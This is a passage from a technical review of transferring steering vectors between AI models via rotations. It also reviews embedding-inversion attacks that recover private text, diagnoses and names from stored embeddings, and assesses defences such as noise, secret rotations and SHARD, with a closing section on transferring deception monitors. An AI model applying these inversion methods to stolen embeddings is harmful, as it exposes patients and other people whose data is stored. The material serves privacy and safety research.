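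Steering towards a word s also changes the score of another word t, to a first approximation in proportion to vₜ·vₛ/‖vₛ‖. A push towards "dog" should therefore raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Checking these side effects tests transfer in much more detail than checking the intended word alone.

### One rotation for thousands of words

Murphy and Brostow tested 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, using 17 language models in total. For each pair, they fitted a rotation on the lens vectors of 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words, none of which shared a stem with the first group. They then compared the side effects of the transferred vector and the target model's own vector on 2,499 other words. They subtracted averages first so that words that rise under any steering would not count as agreement.

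| Map between the models | Correlation of side effects, middle layers | Correlation of side effects, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with rescaled axes | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The rotation's correlation is 92% of the linear map's at both depths. This figure compares how well the two maps reproduce side effects. It doesn't measure how much of the native vector's effect a transferred vector keeps.

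The rotation did even better at promoting the intended word. In late layers, rotated vectors raised the word's log-probability by 17.6 on average, as much as the linear map's vectors did and slightly more than the target model's own vectors (17.3). But the added vectors were as long as a typical activation, which is enough to make the intended word the most likely one in nearly every case. The test could therefore hardly distinguish an excellent vector from a fairly good one, so the side effects are better evidence.

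The rotation with rescaled axes closes most of the remaining gap. It evens out how much the source model's vectors vary in different directions, rotates them, and then gives them the variation typical of the target model's vectors. This nearly matches the linear map, so the two models' spaces seem to differ mainly by a rotation and by how much each model's vectors vary along its own axes.

Some of the agreement comes from the output token vectors, which were already similar across families. When Murphy and Brostow fitted linear maps on these vectors alone, as Lee and colleagues did, the side effects correlated at 0.68 in the middle and late layers. About a quarter of the way through the models' layers, the correlation was only 0.44 to 0.48, while maps fitted on lens vectors still gave about 0.85. Maps fitted on output vectors are therefore a reasonable shortcut near the output, but they work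 poorly in early layers.

Single words are also an easy case, because every model has to predict them. Murphy and Brostow tested something closer to behaviour. They built vectors for seven personality traits in four instruction-tuned models from different families, then transferred them using rotations fitted on activations for single words, excluding words for the traits. The transferred vectors moved every trait that Murphy and Brostow could test in the right direction, with 57% of the native effect on average (95% interval 38% to 78%). This result is in line with Sadeghi and Becker's, and is a more realistic guide for developers than the figures for words.

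In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that a rotation can map one model's activations to another's, using a different kind of intervention. They gave one model a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its activation at "Germany" with another model's activation at "France", which they had rotated and multiplied by a single scale factor. The swap counted as a success if the answer changed to "Paris". Across 12 models from eight families, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when they used the first model's own activation for "France". More flexible maps rarely did better.

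In the same experiment, going from model A to model C through a third model B kept a median of 99% of the direct rotation's accuracy. This supports the view that the models share one space, rather than each pair having a separate map that happens to work. But the shared part may be small, since rotations restricted to 256 directions per model kept a median of 74% of the accuracy. The experiment tested factual recall by replacing a whole activation, so it doesn't show that a vector for honesty or politeness would transfer equally well.

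### From words to images

Murphy and Brostow also transferred word vectors from text-only language models to Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it to fit the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, and added it to the model's representation of a dog photo. Across many such pairs, the model named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when the vectors came from Qwen3-VL itself. When they added the vector to only one half of a picture of two dogs, the model usually reported an elephant in that half alone.

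Which map looked better depended on the steering strength, so a comparison at only one strength would have been misleading. At the lower of two strengths, the linear map succeeded in 85% of tests and the rotation in 72%. At the higher strength, the rotation reached 87%, while the linear map's success rate had fallen from its peak.

Qwen3-VL was trained on images paired with text, which may explain why word vectors work in it. Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested the lens on 19 image classifiers trained without text. These models sort pictures into 1,000 classes identified by numbers rather than by names such as "elephant". For them, the lens uses the vector that the classifier uses to score a class instead of a token's output vector.

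They fitted rotations on just under 600 class names, excluding close relatives of the 120 classes used for testing. A vector transferred from a language model to a classifier raised the intended class's score by 3.1 relative to the other classes, which multiplies its odds by about 22. The classifier's own vector raised the score by 13.5, so the transferred vector had 23% of the native effect on this logarithmic scale. Vectors transferred from a classifier to a language model had 20% of the native effect. The effect was positive in both directions for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, which would be very unlikely without some shared structure.

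Much of that structure is coarse. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes, and the intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. A transferred vector for one breed of dog would therefore mostly steer the model toward dogs in general.

An unrestricted linear map did only slightly better than the rotation, reaching 27% and 23% of the native effect. Murphy and Brostow conclude that a rotation can transfer nearly everything that a linear map can here. This may be too strong, because with fewer than 600 examples the linear map needed a heavy ridge penalty, which pulls it towards a solution closely related to the rotation. With more shared classes, the linear map might have learned differences in scale that could not be learned from these data.

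### When a rotation is enough

Murphy and Brostow show that a rotation and one overall rescaling can match two models' lens vectors exactly when steering has the same side effects in both models and the vectors have the same relative lengths. The side effects depend on the dot products between lens vectors, so together these conditions make all the dot products agree up to one overall scale. After rescaling, the two sets have the same dot products and can differ only by a rotation. The converse holds because rotations leave dot products unchanged.

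Suppose model A's lens vectors are (1, 0) for "dog", (0.8, 0.6) for "puppy" and (0, 1) for "carburetor". Steering towards "dog" raises "puppy" by 0.8 and leaves "carburetor" unchanged. Model B's vectors for the same words are (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). These are A's vectors rotated by 90 degrees, so every dot product is the same as in A. If steering B towards "dog" instead raised "puppy" by only 0.3, no rotation could turn A's vectors into B's.

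The condition restates the question of whether a rotation fits as one about behaviour, which researchers can test without fitting any map. It doesn't explain why the models should respond alike, and in practice they do so only partly. When Murphy and Brostow steered two language models from different families, each with its own lens vectors, the side effects correlated at about 0.45. The figures of 0.72 and 0.78 for transferred vectors are presumably higher because they compare the effects of two vectors on the same target model.

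Murphy and Brostow argue that normalisation keeps the angles between vectors from being arbitrary in most language models. Without it, a network could change those angles by stretching its activations and then undo the stretch in the next layer, as Kornblith and colleagues' algebra allows. Normalisation prevents this by dividing each activation by its length before the next computation. For example, doubling the first axis leaves the normalised versions of (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so a matrix that undoes the stretch would have to leave both alone, and only the identity does. But the stretch also moves the normalised version of (1, 1) from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.89, 0.45), which the identity does not undo. The next layer can still undo rotations and uniform changes of scale, but no other changes.

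This argument explains why the angles between vectors within one model are meaningful. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge that it does not show that two separately trained models differ only by a rotation. They suggest that the Platonic hypothesis would explain such a relationship, because models that learn the same relations among concepts would have matching dot products, but they leave testing this to future work.

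### Vision models that do not fit

The lens vectors of some vision models don't match those of language models, even though their activations are similar. Murphy and Brostow trained a single linear layer to classify images on top of each of 14 versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. The activations shared about 22% of their nearest neighbours with those of language models, but the lens vectors shared only 14%. Versions with random weights in place of the trained layers shared 17%, and larger models matched less well than smaller ones.

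The lens vectors of CLIP and SigLIP2, which learn to match images with captions, agree with those of language models mainly because the lens uses the part of each model that reads text. After Murphy and Brostow removed that part's contribution, CLIP's image component shared 7% to 13% of its neighbours with language models, and SigLIP2's shared only 2% to 3%.

Murphy and Brostow infer that models share their steering responses only if training connects the whole network to a meaningful output, such as words or classes. Their results with V-JEPA 2, a video model, complicate this. Its encoder learned without labels by predicting hidden parts of videos, and its developers then trained a small classifier on top without changing the encoder. Its lens vectors still matched those of fully supervised video models, and steering transferred in both directions. The classifier had several attention layers,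 whereas DINO's had a single linear layer, so the type of classifier may matter more than how the encoder learned.

### Controls for a sound test

When a transferred vector changes the target model's behaviour, the cause could be the concept it represents, the map used to transfer it, or just its size. A sound test needs five controls to tell these causes apart.

- A native vector, built on the target in the same way, shows how much steering is possible there.
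- A random direction of the same length shows how much any push of that size would do. If the native vector raises a score by 3, the random one by 0.5 and the transferred one by 1.75, the transferred vector keeps 1.25 / 2.5, or 50%, of the native effect beyond the random one.
- A shuffled map, fitted after mixing up which examples belong together, tests whether the correspondence matters. Some maps may send almost every vector towards a few directions that strongly affect the target. A random direction would probably miss these, but a shuffled map could still find them.
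- Held-out concepts show that the map works beyond the examples used to fit it. Leaving out the exact word is not enough if "elephants" remains, which is why Murphy and Brostow exclude shared stems and, for the classifiers, related classes. The test questions should be new as well. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models on factual questions, they never used a direction on the questions it came from.
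- Equal side effects keep a vector from winning just because it pushes harder. Researchers should match vectors by how much they disturb unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker do, rather than by length, and repeat the comparison at several levels of disturbance. They should choose the final strength on separate examples, and give the native and transferred vectors the same number of attempts.

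## Harms that transfer would make possible, and the defences

Embedding inversion can often turn embeddings back into the text they were made from. It is the best-documented harm connected with transfer, although the most accurate attacks need no transfer. Many companies store embeddings of private documents so that users can search them, and some keep only the embeddings because they believe nobody can recover the text. How much an attacker can read depends on whether they can run the embedding model, know a few of the texts, or have only the vectors.

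### When the attacker can run the model

Anyone who can run the embedding model can collect as many pairs of text and embedding as they like and use them to train an inverter, a model that predicts the text from the embedding. Vec2text, an inverter that Morris and co-authors published in 2023, recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from embeddings by gtr, a model later used to test vec2vec. Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the test in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) and got 94%.

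Longer texts are harder to recover. Seputis and colleagues recovered only 8% of passages of about 81 tokens exactly from an older OpenAI model's embeddings, although they got most of the individual words right. They also tried passwords from a real leak, which have little meaning for an inverter to use. They recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from the OpenAI model's embeddings, and none from gtr's.

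In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained vec2text inverters for two commercial models and gtr, and tested them on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows how many of the 800 texts in each category the inverters recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing.

| Embedding model | Entries per vector | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
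| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 1,024 | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| gtr | 768 | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health texts were requests on medical subjects, not patient records. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easier to recover. But they ran the attack at a quick setting, so an attacker who spent more time might recover more. The models with longer vectors leaked more, perhaps because longer vectors hold more detail, but three models are too few to establish this.

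These attackers build their tool directly on the target model, so better transfer between models would give them little.

### With a few known texts

An attacker who cannot run the model, perhaps because it is private, may still know the texts behind a few of the vectors. A customer, for example, might know which documents they uploaded. ALGEN, an attack from 2025, applies to this case. *SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) describes it as using a few known pairs of texts and vectors to align the unknown space with a familiar one, and then generating text.

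Kurilenko measured how much an attacker can learn from known pairs in an easier case, where the vectors come from a familiar model but their owner has applied a secret rotation. The attacker estimates the rotation from the known pairs, then searches for each of 500 private paragraphs in a collection of 100,500 paragraphs that includes them.

| Known pairs | Correct paragraph ranked first | Correct paragraph in the first ten |
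|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | 4% | 13% |
| 50 | 54% | 78% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 100% |

This works only for texts the attacker can also find elsewhere, such as published articles or emails from an earlier leak. When Kurilenko removed the private paragraphs from the collection, the best matches shared hardly any words with them. Two different models are also harder to align than a model and its rotated copy. Still, the Vector Linking experiments found most of the shared texts across different models using only 15 known pairs.

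### With only the vectors

Vec2vec learns to translate between embedding models without paired examples, access to the original model or any known text. Jha and colleagues used it to translate embeddings of tweets, medical records and emails into the space of a familiar model, then tested what information they could recover from the translated embeddings.

For the tweets, they guessed which of 19 topics applied by choosing the topic whose embedding was closest. When the two models had different backbones, the guess was correct for 24% to 37% of tweets with translated embeddings, compared with 4% to 22% without translation. With the familiar model's own embeddings of the tweets, it was correct for 24% to 34%. Translation therefore lost almost nothing that this test could detect, but the test is a weak way to identify a topic.

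The medical records were harder. Jha and colleagues made ten guesses per record from 2,673 disease descriptions and counted a success if at least one was correct. When the two models had different backbones, they succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, averaging 20%. Untranslated vectors averaged 9%, while the familiar model's own embeddings gave 76% to 100%. So translation revealed something about the patients but lost most of what the embeddings contained.

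That loss is in line with vec2vec's weak matching accuracy on medical records, which ranged from 1% to 60% across these pairs. But matching accuracy poorly predicted which pairs leaked most. From Granite to gte, vec2vec matched only 8% of records, yet its disease guesses were the most accurate of any pair (36%). From Granite to gtr, it matched 60% of records, but the guesses succeeded for only 19%. Matching a record requires a translation precise enough to distinguish it from thousands of similar records, while revealing a disease only requires one that lands near the disease's name. An attacker can therefore learn diagnoses from an archive even without being able to match its individual records.

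Models with the same backbone leaked far more, and no translation was needed. Among the three models built from BERT, comparing one model's medical embeddings directly with another's disease embeddings succeeded for 40% to 98% of records. Translating the vectors first made the guesses worse in all six cases. A company that builds its private embedding model from a popular public one may therefore get little protection from keeping its model secret.

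Jha and colleagues applied an existing inversion method to the translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. For the most favourable pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed information about the original in up to 80% of cases for emails and 67% for tweets. The standard was low, since the output did not have to be accurate overall. A message to someone called John about a day's trades became a vague sentence about future transactions and "John G". An attacker could learn the subject and sometimes a name this way, but could not reliably recover the text. The translators had also trained on far more embeddings than a small stolen archive would provide.

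### Adding noise or rounding

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every entry of each stored vector. Morris and co-authors suggested noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and Seputis and colleagues confirmed on five collections that this noise sharply reduces how much text vec2text recovers while barely affecting search.

Both can be true because search depends on the dot product between an embedding and a query, whereas an inverter depends on the whole vector. In a vector with 768 entries, the noise has a total length of about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28, more than a quarter of the embedding's length of 1. But the noise points in a random direction, so its dot product with any given query of length 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

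But an attacker can undo part of the noise. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker can query the protected system and estimate how strong the noise is, but never sees a clean embedding. They measured recovery by BLEU, which scores how closely the words and short phrases match the original, here on a scale from 0 to 100. On gtr, an inverter trained on noisy embeddings scored 19. When the attacker first removed some of the noise, the score rose to 49, compared with 63 for an ordinary inverter on clean embeddings. On gte, the corresponding scores were 12, 32 and 44.

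This is possible because embeddings of real texts occupy only part of the space, so some of the noise is recognisable as something no text would produce. Doubling the noise reduced the score on gtr only from 49 to 40.

Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee, but at a much higher cost. It requires that for any two texts x and y, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S | x) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S | y) + δ,

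where δ is a very small probability. A small ε means that seeing the noisy vector barely helps to tell x from y. At ε = 1, Kurilenko found that search was practically useless, with nDCG@10 of at most 0.011. This measure scores the ranking of the first ten results from 0 to 1, and the same models reached 0.30 to 0.73 without noise. The only settings that kept search quality close to normal had ε = 32,768, which allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of e^32,768 and so guarantees nothing. At that level, someone with the clean embeddings could identify the right one for at least 99.5% of the noisy vectors.

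Storing each entry as an 8-bit number also changes the vectors slightly. Seputis and colleagues found that this reduced BLEU from 59 to 19 on one collection, where nDCG@10 stayed at 0.281, but only from 36 to 27 on another. However, their inverter was trained on unrounded vectors. One trained on rounded vectors would probably recover much more, because the usual rounding moves each entry of a vector of length 1 by at most about 0.004, less than half the standard deviation of the noise that Wang and colleagues partly removed.

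Neither test included an attacker who aligned the protected vectors with another model's. Noise may not prevent this, because the attacker estimates the map between the two sets from many vectors at once, and independent noise largely averages out. For example, the average of 3,000 noisy vectors contains only about 1/55 as much noise as a single one. Noise would still make each individual text's vector less accurate after translation.

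### Secret rotations

An owner can instead multiply every stored vector x and every query q by the same secret rotation Q. Since (Qq)·(Qx) = q·x, search results stay exactly the same. An inverter built for the original model fails because the rotation has changed the vectors' directions.

Rotation preserves all distances and angles, which keeps search working but also weakens the protection, because the protected collection has the same shape as the original. In Kurilenko's test, which used vectors with 192 entries, 192 known pairs were enough to recover the rotation almost exactly. With 100 pairs, the realigned vectors had an average cosine of only 0.62 with the correct ones, but this was still enough to identify documents, because the nearest vector among 10,000 was always the right one.

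Shared geometry may let an attacker align the spaces without known pairs. Mini-vec2vec found near-rotations between different embedding models without using any pairs. A model's space is much more similar to a rotated copy of itself than to another model's space, so an attacker who can run the original model on similar texts should find the copy easier to align. This is an inference, because Kurilenko did not test the single rotation against this kind of attack.

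Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, use secret rotations for a different purpose, to run a language model on someone else's server while hiding the text from the server. The user rotates the token vectors and uploads weights altered to match, so the server computes the usual result in a rotated space. Without the rotation, the server could find the correct token within ten guesses more than 35% of the time. The rotation cut this to at most 1.3% and raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by no more than 0.4%.

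Yukhimchuk and colleagues tested attackers who try to recover the rotation by aligning the altered weights with the public version of the model. These attacks failed mainly because the user had trained the model further in private. Without that training, the lengths of the token vectors alone would identify almost every token, since a rotation leaves lengths unchanged. They concede that an attacker who knows some of the texts might do better than those they tested, and Kurilenko's results with known pairs suggest this is a serious gap.

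### Using many rotations

SHARD, Kurilenko's own defence, replaces the single rotation with many. It divides each vector into a short unprotected part u, which contains the directions with the most variation, and a remainder r. It sorts the documents into groups according to u and gives each group c its own secret rotation H_c. For a document in group c, the user rotates the query's remainder r_q in the same way, and the rotation cancels:

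(H_c r_q)·(H_c r) = r_q·r.

Adding the dot product of the unprotected parts gives the original ranking. The only loss comes from first using u to choose a shortlist, which lowered nDCG@10 by at most 0.009 across ten tests.

When each group has its own rotation, a known pair helps an attacker with only that pair's group. With a single rotation, 32 known pairs were enough to identify at least 90% of the protected remainders. With 256 groups and known pairs spread among all of them, this took 8,192 pairs, or 32 per group. But an attacker whose known texts all concern one subject could still expose that subject with a few dozen pairs.

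Kurilenko also tested whether an inverter could recover the text. On gtr, hiding the rotations reduced the average word overlap between the recovered text and the original from 0.67 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight known pairs restored much of the overlap when the unprotected part was wide. The unprotected part also reveals roughly what each document is about and lets an attacker find documents that exist elsewhere. Changing the secret rotations does not prevent this, because u stays the same. Kurilenko therefore presents SHARD as a way to slow attackers down rather than a guarantee.

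Encrypting the query adds protection but slows the search. With homomorphic encryption, the server can compute similarity scores from a query that it cannot read. Reranking 128 candidates this way took a median of 2.4 to 3.0 seconds on one workstation, and the encrypted scores came to about 30 megabytes. The stored documents are not encrypted, which keeps the computation manageable. *Transform Before You Query* (He, Fei and colleagues, 2025) cites a fully encrypted scheme that needed nearly two days for one query over 4,096 items.

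### Moving queries into another space

He et al. use an alignment map as a defence. A user who doesn't want a search provider to read their queries embeds each one with a small local model, then uses the map to translate the embedding into the provider's space. The provider never receives the text, and the translated vector differs enough from the provider's own embedding of the query to disrupt an inverter, a model that reconstructs text from embeddings.

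The loss in search quality depends heavily on the map and on how many results the user looks at. He et al. paired gtr, as the provider's model, with four small local models, using maps fitted on part of the Natural Questions collection. The table shows recall, the share of relevant passages that a search finds, on Natural Questions itself.

| Query vector | Recall in the first 5 | Recall in the first 100 |
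|---|---|---|
| Provider's own model | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Neural network map | 0.51–0.54 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Linear map | 0.20–0.25 | 0.51–0.58 |

On this collection, the loss in the first 100 results is 5 to 7 percentage points even with the better map, more than the roughly 1% to 4% that He and colleagues describe. The network's loss was usually lower on the smaller collections. The linear results fit the earlier finding that fitted maps often perform badly in search. The neural network did much better here than in Zhao and colleagues' tests, perhaps because He and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the collection rather than on 10,000 pairs.

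Vec2text's BLEU score fell from 52 on the provider's own embeddings to below 5 on the translated ones. But the provider can still learn what a query is about. For a question about where the body best absorbs iron, Vec2text produced a garbled passage that was still about absorbing iron. The provider also sees which documents match the query, and those documents reveal the query's subject however the user computed the vector.

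He and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to guess both the local model and the map from practically unlimited possibilities. That argument is weak, because an attacker doesn't need the exact map. For the search to work, the defence has to place each query close to where the provider's model would have placed it, and an inverter needs that same closeness. He and colleagues tested only a standard vec2text inverter, not one trained on translated queries or an attacker who tries to align the spaces, so the inverter's low scores are weak evidence of security.

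SHARD was the only one of these defences that kept search nearly intact while reducing what an attacker could learn by aligning embeddings using known pairs, and the reduction was only partial. Companies would do better to guard stored embeddings as carefully as the texts themselves, and Elaasar and Lopes similarly call for access controls.

### How much risk transfer adds

Transfer might also help people to steer models towards harmful behaviour, or to reuse attacks prepared on open models against other models.

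Transferring steering vectors seems to add little risk, although this is inferred from who has access to models and has not been measured. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders normally lack for a closed model, so a transferred vector is of no use to them. With an open model, anyone who can add a vector to the activations can also retrain the weights, which is a more powerful way to change the model's behaviour. They could also build a native steering vector from a few hundred examples, and it would usually work better than a transferred one. Transfer might save them some effort, but it would not let them do anything new. This argument would not hold for a service that let customers add their own steering vectors without giving them the weights.

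Someone who steals embeddings can have the vectors without the model that produced them. Translation again adds little if that model is public or sold commercially, because the thief can usually run it. But if the model is private, translation could reveal information that the thief had no other way to read. The added risk is therefore greatest for organisations that rely on keeping their embedding model secret to protect their data.

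The same kind of map could also transfer safety monitors to new models. If a developer had built a deception probe from examples that were hard to collect, they could adapt it to the next model before anyone had labelled that model's outputs. This would be most useful early on, when the developer knows least about how the new model behaves.

The two uses need different maps, though. A developer can run both models on the same texts to get as many paired examples as they want. Translation without pairs is mainly useful to someone who cannot run one of the models. Some such people have innocent reasons, such as an organisation that has lost both its documents and the model that embedded them, but these cases are probably rare. Better methods for fitting maps from pairs should therefore help defenders more than attackers, while better methods for translating without pairs should mostly help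 attackers.

### Whether attackers or defenders need the more reliable transfer

In most cases, defenders seem to need more reliable transfer than attackers do, because rare failures can harm a defender, whereas an attacker can benefit even if transfer seldom works. This conclusion comes from reasoning, as no experiment has compared what the two need.

If an attacker correctly learns a diagnosis from only 1% of the 100,000 medical records in a translated archive, the attack still exposes 1,000 patients. A transferred monitor that catches 95% of a model's dangerous actions is far more accurate by most standards. But if the model attempts 100 such actions and the misses are independent, the monitor's chance of catching them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

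An attacker who wants one particular person's diagnosis gains little from a 1% success rate. Even with a whole archive, the attacker may be unable to tell correct guesses from plausible wrong ones, which makes the information harder to exploit. A defender, meanwhile, does not always have to catch every case, for example when the aim is to find out whether a new model deceives users at all. The weakest of the transferred truthfulness probes caught 24% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. A monitor with that catch rate would flag at least one of 20 deceptive answers with a probability of 1 − 0.76²⁰, or 99.6%, if its misses were independent. A real monitor may instead miss the same kind of deception every time, and someone would have to check the flagged answers for false alarms.

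Defenders are better placed to make transfer reliable. They can fit the map on as many texts as they like, test the transferred monitor on labelled answers, and build a native one if it falls short. An attacker who has only vectors can do none of this and may not know whether the translation worked. But this advantage only helps defenders who run the tests. A map that is too unreliable to support a monitor could still expose some of the people in a stolen archive.
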